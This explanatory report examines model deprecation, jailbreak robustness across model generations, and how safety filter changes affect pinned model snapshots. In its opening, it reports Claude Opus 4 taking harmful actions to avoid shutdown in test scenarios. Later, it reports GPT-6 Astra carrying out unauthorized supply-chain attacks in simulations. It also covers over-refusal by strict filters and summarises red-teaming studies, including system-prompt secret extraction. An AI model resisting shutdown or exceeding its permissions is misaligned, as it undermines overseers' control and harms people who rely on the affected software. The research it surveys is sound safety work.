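Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* adds two concerns specific to AI. First, a model facing replacement might behave dangerously. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own continued existence, especially if its replacement did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when a scenario left it no ethical option, it sometimes took harmful actions to avoid being shut down. Second, models might have morally significant experiences or preferences that retirement could affect. Anthropic calls this the most speculative of its reasons for caution.

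Partly in response, Anthropic promised to preserve its released models' weights for at least as long as the company exists. When it deprecates a model, it also interviews the model and records its preferences about future models, without promising to act on them. In a trial of this process, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement. It asked Anthropic to standardize the interviews and to give more support to users who valued a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a trial version of a support page.

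Neither concern is a strong reason to keep serving a faulty snapshot. The shutdown tests were fictional, and Anthropic eventually retires its models, so an early withdrawal changes only the date. Keeping the weights would also let Anthropic bring the model back if the fault turned out to be less serious than it seemed, or if someone found a good fix. Anthropic could even hold the interview after an emergency withdrawal.

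Some users would like Anthropic to keep every old model available. Anthropic objects that the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models, since even an unpopular snapshot needs machines ready to run it. A faulty snapshot costs even more if it needs its own probe or patch.

Providers have to retire old models because of cost, but cost doesn't determine which ones should go first. Anthropic is exploring ways to keep a few models available to the public after retirement as costs fall. If it can keep only a few, each faulty snapshot it kept would take the place of a sound one that customers also wanted.

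## Are older snapshots more dangerous than newer ones?

When researchers ran the same tests on successive versions of models, newer versions were often no safer, and some were worse. This weakens the case for early retirement, which assumes that newer models are safer. The assumption seems reasonable, since developers of newer models can learn from more safety research and more reported attacks, but these tests often didn't support it.

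### Ten OpenAI snapshots

Besides their hate speech experiment, Evertz and colleagues attacked ten OpenAI snapshots. They put a secret key in the system prompt, told the model to keep it confidential, and tried to make the model reveal it. Each snapshot faced about 1,000 attempts, divided evenly among 16 types of attack.

| Family | Snapshot | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | `gpt-3.5-turbo-1106` | 4.6% |
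| | `gpt-3.5-turbo-0125` | 16.1% |
| GPT-4 | `gpt-4-0314` | 9.6% |
| | `gpt-4-0613` | 8.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | `gpt-4-1106-preview` | 1.8% |
| | `gpt-4-0125-preview` | 2.1% |
| | `gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09` | 2.3% |
| GPT-4o | `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` | 1.0% |
| | `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | 0.1% |
| | `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` | 0.2% |

Moving from the first GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshot to the second would have made a customer's model more than three times as easy to attack. GPT-4o improved tenfold between its first two snapshots, but that figure is based on about ten successful attacks on the first and one on the second. The other differences between snapshots in the same model family are small enough to be due to chance.

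GPT-4o resisted attacks much better than GPT-4, so there is some progress between families. But release date is a poor guide to safety. `gpt-3.5-turbo-0125` and `gpt-4-0125-preview` have the same date in their names, yet attacks succeeded more than seven times as often on the GPT-3.5 model.

The test also measures only one kind of fault, leaking a key. That fault matters to a firm that keeps confidential instructions in its system prompt, but a model that rarely leaks keys might still give harmful advice.

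Evertz and colleagues found that how someone runs a model can matter as much as its version. They tested open models compressed by storing the weights at lower precision to save memory. One packaged version of Llama 2 7B revealed the key in 11% of attempts at full precision and in 30% when compressed to four bits per weight. With a different package of the same model, the rate fell from 6% to 4%.

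### Four generations of Gemma

Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, searched for weaknesses in one model from each generation of Google's Gemma family. A program turned 400 harmful requests from a public test set into attacks. Over 200 rounds, it altered and combined the attacks, keeping the best of each kind. Another AI model judged the answers, and an attack counted as successful only if the answer was harmful and not a refusal. Mitra ran the search three times on each model.

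The second column below gives the average success rate of the program's final attacks, and the third gives the success rate of the original 400 requests. The last three columns break down the final attacks by type of harm.

| Model | Final attacks | Original requests | Cybercrime | Misinformation | Chemical and biological |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 (7B, 2024) | 21.3% | 5.2% | 70.4% | 7.4% | 13.0% |
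| Gemma 2 (9B, 2024) | 19.0% | 5.2% | 47.2% | 16.7% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 (12B, 2025) | 33.7% | 11.3% | 83.3% | 79.6% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 4 (31B, 2026) | 12.3% | 4.6% | 1.9% | 52.8% | 0.0% |

Someone who upgraded from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 for safety would have ended up with a more vulnerable model, at least by this measure. All three Gemma 3 runs had higher success rates than any run on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4, and Gemma 3 was also the worst on the original requests. But three runs per model are too few to rule out chance. Comparing two models involves six results, which can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways. Two of those put the three highest results in one group, so chance alone would produce such a clean split one time in ten.

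Mitra suspects that Gemma 3 got worse because adding image support, which was new in that generation, disrupted its safety training. Changes in the training data or method, or the model's greater ability, could also explain it. Gemma 4 handles images too and had the lowest overall rate, so adding images doesn't have to make a model less safe.

The overall rate can also mislead a customer who cares about one kind of harm. Gemma 4 gave no harmful answers about chemical or biological weapons, but it produced misinformation far more often than Gemma 1. That result varied widely between runs, and all the rates depend on the judge. A larger model reviewed 46 answers that the judge had labeled harmful and gave 34 of them the same label.

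Mitra then replayed each generation's attacks, unchanged, on the other three. Only 1.4% to 7.9% produced harmful answers, depending on the pair of models. This is an argument for forced upgrades, because moving customers to a different model would break most attacks already in circulation, even if the new model were no more robust. The benefit would last only until somebody searched for new attacks.

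### Eight commercial models and their refusals

Commercial models show a similarly mixed pattern. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) used 726 prompts in which 26 experienced red-teamers sought help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behavior. Half of the prompts included an image, and the other half made equivalent requests in text alone. The researchers sent all of them to four models and later to the models' successors. Annotators who didn't know which model had written each answer gave 82,256 ratings of harmfulness on a five-point scale.

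| Older model → newer model | All prompts | With images | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | 9% → 27% | 30% → 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9% → 19% | 5% → 19% | 12% → 20% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 62% → 55% | 61% → 50% | 63% → 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 39% → 34% | 47% → 35% | 31% → 33% |

The attack success rate rose for the OpenAI and Anthropic models and fell for those from Mistral (Pixtral) and Alibaba (Qwen). Pixtral was still by far the easiest to attack after improving. A customer choosing a model for safety would have gained much more by changing providers than by waiting for the next version.

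For the insurance firm, the effect of moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 would depend on whether its claims tool reads images. GPT-5 did slightly better with text alone. If the tool also reads photographs of damaged cars, the relevant rate is the one for prompts with images, which tripled.

Some of the rise might come from the annotators, since 17 people rated the first set of answers and 12 rated the second. A stricter second panel can't fully explain the rise, though, because the rates for Pixtral and Qwen fell. The paper also reports lower rates for two older models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, in its main text than in its full table of results. Using the main text's figures would make the rise larger.

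The newer GPT and Claude models also refused far fewer requests outright, so some of the rise may have occurred because they answer more requests rather than because their defenses are weaker.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tried to separate these effects in two closely related versions of Claude. One automated attack succeeded 8.75% of the time on Fable 5.1 and 5.02% on the older Fable 5. But Fable 5.1 also answered more of the adversarial prompts, 76.4% compared with 56.1%. Among answered prompts, the success rates were closer, at 12.1% for Fable 5.1 and 9.7% for Fable 5. With another type of attack, a gap remained even among answered prompts, which the study interprets as a genuine loss of robustness.

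A potential victim is equally protected whether a model withholds dangerous instructions out of good judgment or excessive caution. The difference matters to the customer, though, because an older model that seems safe may also be refusing ordinary work.

### Known attacks keep working

The best evidence for upgrading comes from tests of published attacks. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reran 11 of them on four Llama models and eight GPT models, using 60 harmful questions, and counted an attack as successful only if the model fully answered the original question. Newer models generally resisted better, most clearly when compared with older models in the same family. Some small models also did well, but only because they couldn't follow the attackers' complicated instructions.

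This result is compatible with the less encouraging ones. Developers can train later models against published attacks. But Mitra's program made new attacks for each model, and Ford and colleagues commissioned original prompts. A newer model is probably better prepared for attacks its developer has seen, but that doesn't make it more robust against new ones.

Old attacks can also work on newer models if somebody adapts them. *REPRO* (2026) reports that attacks found on Grok-2 often worked on Grok-3 and Grok-4.1 with minor changes, although it didn't measure the rate. Mitra's low transfer rates are for attacks replayed word for word, so they probably understate what a persistent attacker could reuse.

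Researchers found that a jailbreak more than seven months old still worked on many leading models, Futurism reported. One reason may be that providers make jailbreaks hard to report. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) says that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete way to report one. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, exclude jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws.

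In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon. The company sent only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave believe companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but the companies decide how serious it is and how quickly to act.

Delays like this make an old snapshot more dangerous even though its weights never change. It resists any given attack exactly as well as it did at launch, but attackers learn more about it. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how much that knowledge can help them by comparing two leading systems released six months apart. AISI's experts needed ten minutes to break the first system's safeguards against biological misuse, because a publicly known attack worked. For the second, they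 had to develop a new attack and needed more than seven hours. If they had published it, the next person might have needed only minutes.

*Security Stress Test*, an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, describes the extreme case, in which the developer can't patch copies that people have already downloaded. A jailbreak that someone shares will work on those copies indefinitely. If a provider never updates the filters for a pinned snapshot, a shared jailbreak can likewise keep working until the snapshot is retired.

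Comparisons between old and new models depend on when the tests took place. Testing each model at launch leaves out what attackers later learned about the old one. Testing both today exposes the old model to years of known attacks, while the new one may have serious faults that nobody has had time to find.

### Robustness comes from safety work

AISI attributes gains like the fortyfold difference between its two systems mainly to the work companies put into defenses, rather than to the models simply being newer. It points to better safety training, real-time filters such as Anthropic's, and faster repair of universal jailbreaks. In AISI's comparison, capability, measured by scores on a difficult science test, accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack (R² = 0.097).

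In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies describes a model whose safeguards took about five hours to break for the biological requests its developer had worked hardest to block, but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The model's age can't explain this difference, since both times are for the same model.

Current models differ just as much. In 2026, the nonprofit research group FAR.AI attacked four leading models under identical conditions. It estimated how much an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a given field, such as biology or hacking. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one would cost more than $14,000. An attacker could find one for Gemini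 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 with less than $300, and the cheapest, for hacking requests to Grok, cost $24.

These prices also make Mitra's finding that few attacks carry over between generations less reassuring. A forced upgrade to a poorly defended model would make an attacker start again, but starting again might cost very little.

Anyone deciding whether to force an upgrade needs to know where the newer model's protection comes from. If it comes from a filter, the provider could put a similar filter around the old snapshot and let customers keep the weights they tested. If it comes from safety training, it is in the new weights, and customers have to switch to get it. Public tests rarely show which it is, because researchers usually reach commercial models through an API and can't see the filters behind it. Ford and colleagues list this among the limitations of their study.

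Old snapshots may be more dangerous in practice because Anthropic and OpenAI have put new filters mainly around their stronger models, not because of anything in the old weights.

More capable models can also have faults that were less common in older ones. In September 2026, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. A customer who lets a model run software on its own should check for this behavior before upgrading, even if the new model is better at refusing weapons requests.

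### What the model can do once it fails

A model's danger depends on how useful its answers are to an attacker as well as how easily the attacker can break it. Suppose attacks succeed 30% of the time on an old snapshot, and 10% of the resulting answers would help someone build a weapon. Attacks on its successor succeed 10% of the time, but 60% of those answers would help. An attacker would get useful help from 3% of attempts on the old model and 6% on the new one, so the newer model would be twice as dangerous despite being harder to break.

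The numbers are invented, but capability really has grown quickly. According to AISI, models in late 2023 completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks. Two years later, the best averaged 50%, and one had completed tasks that usually require more than ten years of human experience.

A jailbreak also doesn't necessarily make a strong model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues found that two attacks badly damaged Claude Opus 4's scientific reasoning. But *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards, and found that the models kept their capabilities. If that holds widely, attackers who break the newest models will get most of what those models can do.

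This supports Anthropic's practice of sending some blocked requests to an older model, but some old snapshots may still be dangerous. In mid-2024, AISI first saw a model beat human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments, and by late 2025 every leading model it tested could do so. A snapshot from early 2025 may seem obsolete to customers but still give competent laboratory advice.

Low capability doesn't protect a customer's own users from a model's faults. A model can agree with someone's delusions without being good at science, and the plaintiffs suing over GPT-4o describe harm from conversation, not from expert knowledge. A weaker model may also be more likely to get a drug dose wrong.

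A newer model will be safer for people in distress if its developer has trained it to respond to them better, as OpenAI did with GPT-5 Instant in October 2025. But OpenAI's GPT-4o update that April was worse for them than the model it replaced. A provider might therefore have a stronger reason to move customers off an old chatbot that encourages delusions than off an equally old model that can be jailbroken into answering questions about weapons, if that second model knows too little to help someone build a weapon.

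## Does changing the filters break the promise of stability?

A provider that puts a new filter around an old snapshot keeps its literal promise, which covers only the weights. But customers pay for answers, and a filter update can suddenly block some of them without changing the model's identifier.

Updating the filter doesn't change the answers that pass it. But when the filter starts blocking a harmless request, the customer gets no answer, which is a bigger change than most new snapshots would make. So in practice, a filter update breaks the promise of stability to the extent that it blocks harmless requests that used to go through.

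Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* predicts only "minor differences" in behavior from changes to the serving system. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) is stricter and counts an undisclosed filter change as a "silent update" if it materially affects users, even if the weights stay the same. The same change would not count if the provider disclosed it.

### What outsiders can check

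*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, an audit from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), examined whether outsiders can connect a published safety evaluation to the system that answers their requests. It reviewed public documentation from 13 providers, seven that develop models and six that host them. No provider documented everything needed to make that connection. The documents did not consistently name the version evaluated, show customers which version was answering them, or explain which changes would lead the provider to repeat the evaluation.

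Abraham and Bucknall found much the same at nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine used versioned identifiers, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the weights, system prompt and filters in service matched the ones evaluated. Customers have to take the provider's word that they match, although the finding doesn't show that any differed.

The ICML audit also included four small tests on live systems, and behavior varied across all of them. One examined replies that steer the user toward something safer without refusing, which a count of refusals would miss. Another compared DeepSeek V3 at different endpoints, the addresses where programs send requests. A third compared languages within a single deployment, and the last sent prompts over 30 days with settings meant to remove randomness.

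The tests couldn't identify the cause, because an outsider sees only the request and the reply. Suppose a model answers a question about household poisons on the first day and declines it on the twentieth. The provider may have retrained the model, added a sentence to the system prompt, tightened a filter that substitutes a stock refusal, or moved the request to machines that store the weights at lower precision. Any of these could produce the same reply. Only the provider can find the cause, by changing one part while holding the others fixed. A difference between languages may not involve a change, since the same filter might work less well in Russian than in English.

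*The name is not the model*, an experiment from June 2026, tested a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro by sending 100 harmful requests both directly to Google and through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. A panel of eleven AI models judged 57% of the replies through OpenRouter harmful, compared with 12% of those from Google. Switching off Google's adjustable filters hardly changed the lower rate, so those filters probably weren't the reason for it. The difference could still have come from a hidden system prompt, a filter that customers can't switch off, or different weights.

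Over twelve days, the number of requests that the model agreed to through OpenRouter fell from 57 to 19, although the dated version string stayed the same. The drop is too large to be due to chance, but the count relied on a tag in the model's replies, so a change in how the model formatted them could explain part of the drop. Google's own API also didn't recognize the dated string, so the only evidence that it referred to a fixed snapshot is OpenRouter's claim.

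Customers can at least detect that something has changed. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes how to monitor an endpoint by comparing its answers over time. A related method uses prompts for which the model assigns almost equal probability to two next words, so that even a tiny change alters the answer.

Such methods suit changes to weights or hardware. They could easily miss a new filter, because it doesn't change the answers it lets through. A customer worried about filters would do better to keep a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous and send them every day. *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies* similarly proposes that researchers attach a small set of checks, including checks on refusals, to papers that rely on commercial models. Independent testers may also face a legal obstacle, since Abraham and Bucknall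 found that six of the nine companies have terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly do so.

### The Google AI Studio complaints

In March 2026, users of Google AI Studio complained that its filter had become much stricter. In the forum thread *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, one user dated the change to around March 11. Users said the filter used to stop an answer partway and leave the partial text on the screen, but now it replaced the whole answer with a "Content blocked" message.

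One user cited a blocked answer about a baby eating ice cream. Others said that the same request sometimes went through on a second try, that turning off the adjustable filters made no difference, and that blocked answers still used up their quota.

In *Content blocked bug*, a Google representative called the change a "safety check related update" and later promised to share users' feedback with the team. Users in *Why aren't the developers providing any comments about the new censorship system?* mentioned that Logan Kilpatrick of Google had also asked for feedback and that another employee had commented that the filter blocks dangerous content. Two weeks after the change, people who had supplied examples said they were still waiting for an explanation, and some asked Google to restore the old version. The main thread was still active on November 20, with 322 replies and 22,303 views, according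 to a list of related topics in *Please pay attention and provide your feedback*.

Google confirmed in its reply that it had changed a safety check on purpose, which some users had doubted, but not that the filter blocks more than before. Users may have noticed false positives more because each one now removed a whole answer instead of the last few lines. They published examples but no rates. Many of them were writing fiction or role-playing, and Google's terms described AI Studio as a tool for developers and "not for consumer use". These users had a weaker claim to stability than a company that had pinned a production model, but such a company would have had just as much trouble finding out what had changed.

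### A low average can hide a large loss

Suppose a company sends a million harmless requests a month to a pinned model, and a filter update raises the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.5%. The filter now blocks 5,000 harmless requests a month instead of 1,000. If the extra 4,000 are spread evenly, most users will probably try again or never notice.

Suppose the company has two products. One summarizes insurance claims and sends 990,000 of the requests. The other answers hospital pharmacists' questions about poisons and sends the remaining 10,000.

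| Product | Requests a month | Blocked before the update | Blocked after an even rise | Blocked after a rise in poison questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims | 990,000 | 990 | 4,950 | 990 |
| Poison questions | 10,000 | 10 | 50 | 4,010 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The overall rate is 0.5% in both cases, so a provider that checks only the average would see no difference. But if the whole rise falls on the poison questions, the pharmacists lose two in every five answers to them, and the company may have to withdraw the product.

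Real filters concentrate their blocks this way. Anthropic warns users of Fable 5 and 5.1 to expect high block rates in cybersecurity, and doesn't recommend either model for professional biology research or drug development. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a guide for Amazon's cloud customers, reports "materially higher" refusal rates than earlier Claude models and advises developers to treat refusals as a normal part of how their software runs.

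A rise in false positives, even if spread evenly, can hurt a product that needs many requests to finish one task. If an automated assistant makes 50 requests per task, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of being a false positive, about 5% of tasks will hit at least one. If that chance rises to 0.5%, about 22% will.

### When a different model answers

In fallback, another model answers a blocked request. This looks like the clearest breach of pinning, because the customer names one snapshot and gets an answer from another.

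Falling back to another model after a refusal is less of a breach than it looks on Anthropic's API, because customers have to switch the feature on. The fallback model must be on a list that Anthropic permits, and Anthropic marks the response so the developer can tell what happened. Without fallback, the developer gets a refusal and can decide what to do next. If a provider switched models without asking the customer, it would break the pin, as Google did when it redirected a dated Gemini name in 2025.

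Consent doesn't make the product stable, however, because every filter update can now change which model answers. If *f* is the share of requests that go to the fallback model, and the two models have error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂, the product's overall error rate is

e = (1 − f) · e₁ + f · e₂

Suppose the pinned model makes serious errors in 5% of answers and the fallback model in 8%. If a stricter filter raises the share of requests sent to the fallback model from 2% to 10%, the overall error rate rises only from 5.06% to 5.3%. But for the requests that switched models, the rate rises from 5% to 8%. The customer therefore has to test both models, particularly on the kinds of request most likely to trigger the filter.

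Safety testers have the same problem, since they could unknowingly mix the results of two models in one score. UK AISI's testing software requires evaluators to list any fallback models, and uses them only when a safety filter has declined the request.

### Filter versions, notices and block codes

If each filter had a version number, customers could see when the safeguards around a pinned model had changed. They shouldn't be able to stay on the old filter, though, because attackers could then choose it too.

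Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring providers to log changes to filters, system prompts and routing within a fixed period. None of the nine companies they examined tied its content policy to particular model versions, and only two flagged safety-relevant changes in their release notes.

Anthropic has published at least one dated notice of a filter change. It updated Fable's biology filter on its own platform on August 6, 2026, and the versions sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft were to follow. For a while, the same model could have different filters depending on where a customer bought it.

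OpenAI's *Changelog* records other changes to models already in service. In February 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 run about 40% faster and said the weights were unchanged. In March, it fixed a bug in how GPT-5.4 processed images, without changing the model's name. No entry between mid-January and August 7 lists a stricter or looser filter on an existing model. Customers can't tell whether OpenAI made no such change or made one without announcing it there.

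Customers also need to know why a request failed. One Google user got a blocked image request to work by removing the words "from star wars", and concluded that the problem had been copyright. With a label on the block, the user might not have had to guess. Anthropic's API marks a filtered response as a refusal and gives the policy area, according to the company's *Refusals and fallback*. Such labels also help researchers, because a benchmark that ignores the serving system can't distinguish a model that failed from a service that refused, as *IBIB* (2026) points out. *IBIB* found no documented case of a published benchmark making that mistake, but leaderboards don't keep the records that would reveal one.

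OpenAI's Safety Usage Dashboard, released on June 23, 2026, shows customers their blocked requests, using identifiers that customers attach for their own users. It is probably most useful for finding one user who keeps triggering the filter. A sudden rise in blocked requests across many users would suggest that the filter had changed, but the customer would still have to check whether those requests were harmless.

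Providers can object that detailed notices help attackers. Announcing that a filter now catches a certain way of disguising weapons questions would reveal that the disguise used to work and might still work on platforms waiting for the update. Attackers could also use precise block codes to work out what to reword.

This is a good reason to keep filter rules and thresholds secret, but customers don't need them. The company with the poison-information product needs the date of the change, the subject area and the expected rise in false positives. Attackers would learn little from these details, since they can already see when their requests stop working. Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist disclosure rules for other reasons too, including the cost of compliance and the loss of flexibility.

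### Testing filters in advance and loosening them for some customers

Developers can already test how their software handles a refusal by using a special string, given in Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, that triggers one. But they can't use the string to find out which of their ordinary requests a new filter would block.

Before a new filter starts blocking requests, a provider could run it in the background, as Anthropic did for a month with its weapons filter, and report to each customer how many of its requests the filter would have blocked. An urgent jailbreak might leave only a day for this, but a day would be enough for the poison-information product. It sends about 330 questions a day, and the customer would easily notice a report that the filter would have blocked more than 130 of them.

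Some customers need looser filters permanently, and providers have begun offering them to security professionals. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is free, but applicants must identify themselves, describe their work and attest to their security controls, according to its *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*. They must also let Anthropic retain their data, which may rule out firms with strict confidentiality rules. OpenAI's Daybreak program has two tiers for approved defenders. The lower tier offers general-purpose models for work such as finding vulnerabilities, and the upper tier adds models trained for tasks such as testing whether an attack works.

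Checking who customers are makes sense when the same answer could help a defender or an attacker. It also lets a provider tighten the filter for everyone else without breaking legitimate security products. But these checks wouldn't help an app like Darcy's, whose users need to describe sexual violence and have no security credentials to show.

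## How serious must a fault be to override stability, and who decides?

In June 2026, the US government's response to a reported jailbreak led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 from every customer three days after releasing it. The model returned on July 1 with a new filter. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how dangerous the fault was and had no agreed way to measure the danger.

### The suspension of Fable 5

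On June 9, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity program, while Fable 5 went to the public. Fable 5's filters sent risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

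On June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive requiring it to block all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. (US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export.) Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown.

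Pinning Fable 5 didn't protect customers, and they received none of Anthropic's usual 60 days' notice. Customers who had stayed on older Claude models kept their access because the directive didn't cover those models.

The government's reasons are known mostly second-hand. The risk intelligence firm RANE (2026) reported that Amazon had given the administration a report on a jailbreak that threatened national security, and that the White House worried about China's access to the model. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that researchers at several other companies had reportedly jailbroken the model too, and that the administration described its source as a "highly credible trusted partner". It says the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. So officials may have objected to the company's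 response as well as to the fault.

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic argued that recalling models over faults this small would essentially halt new releases by every leading developer.

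Anthropic's main defense was that weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. After reviewing their report, Anthropic said that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

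If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 kept very little from attackers, who could have got the same help elsewhere. But the comparison covers only the examples in Amazon's report, so it doesn't show whether the same technique could have got Fable 5 to do something harder. That matters because the model behind the filters was much better at hacking than the models in the comparison. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it published no results on harder targets.

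Anthropic also played down the exploit code, describing the behavior as routine defensive work that its filters blocked only out of caution. But Anthropic's later list of what Fable 5's filters should block included developing exploits, in a category it calls "high-risk dual use". At least one output in Amazon's report seems to belong in that category.

CNAS took no side on how severe the jailbreak was. It argued that jailbreaks are unavoidable and that governments should respond to the risk each one creates. It also made a comparison that helps Anthropic. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours, yet the model was still publicly available in June, presumably after OpenAI had repaired it. A broader jailbreak had therefore caused less disruption, although Fable 5 had more dangerous abilities.

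The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and says companies should consider whether they need a way to check their users' nationality.

### The return with a new filter

On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms the next day. Customers on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services waited longer.

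Anthropic trained a new filter with the government's help. The filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and Anthropic says the output that gets through in the remaining cases isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies only to that technique, so we can't use it to predict how well the filter will block a new one.

The filter also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish how many more, so a software company could not tell in advance how much of its work the filter would interrupt. In Anthropic's own apps, users see a notice when the filter blocks a request, and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Blocked biology requests now go to the stronger Opus 5, according to a later Anthropic post.

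Before the suspension, Fable 5 was already strict enough to be hard to use for some purposes, and the new filter made it stricter. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%.

The outside evidence on the safeguards is favorable but limited. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. Fable 5 also did well in the tests reported in FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, but FAR.AI ran them after the new filter was added, so they provide little evidence of how dangerous the model was on June 12.

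### Anthropic's draft severity scale

The dispute might have been shorter if both sides had been able to rate the jailbreak on the same scale. Once Fable 5 was back, Anthropic published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, on which it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It gives a jailbreak four scores:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including other AI models. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or help that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
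- Breadth is how many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get the technique. A public one gets the full score, and one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter is keeping secret gets 0.

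If *G*, *B*, *W* and *D* stand for these scores, in that order, the starting level *L*₀ is

L₀ = 0, if G = 0

L₀ = band(G + B + W + D), if G > 0

where "band" converts the total into a level: none (0), low (1), medium (2), high (3) or critical (4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" meant five, a critical jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a low one.

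The final level can be higher than *L*₀ but never lower. Assessors might raise it if the jailbreak exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, if nobody can fix it soon, or if it becomes much worse when combined with another known fault. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives two of Anthropic's sample ratings. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behavior across many hacking tasks is level 4, and a harmless demonstration of a database attack found in common tutorials is level 0.

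Anthropic uses a real vulnerability, Log4Shell, to show how a rating can change over time. Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, was a flaw in Log4j, a logging tool built into many other programs. It let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large, and the other three scores would have counted as well.

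Now suppose somebody uses the same jailbreak today and the model behaves identically, finding the same flaw. By now every security scanner detects that flaw, so the attacker's capability gain is zero. The scoring stops there, and the jailbreak is level 0 even if the technique is public and works on the first try.

By this rule, the jailbreak in Amazon's report would probably also be level 0, if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models holds for everything the technique could do. The government treated the same finding as grounds for an immediate restriction. With a shared scale, the two sides would have known which tests to run, but to settle their disagreement they would still have had to agree on what other models could do.

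Rating a fault by comparison with other models makes sense when deciding whether to withdraw a single model, but it works poorly as a rule for a whole industry. Suppose five companies' models share a fault that helps attackers. Each company can rate its own fault at level 0 because the other four models have it too, and leave it unpatched, even though attackers would lose that help if all five companies acted. The rule also lowers the severity rating of faults in old snapshots whenever a competitor releases a stronger model.

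FAR.AI's leaderboard launched with a different kind of standard, a minimum set of safeguards drawn from defenses that other developers already use. A company can't excuse falling short of that minimum by pointing to a competitor's weak model.

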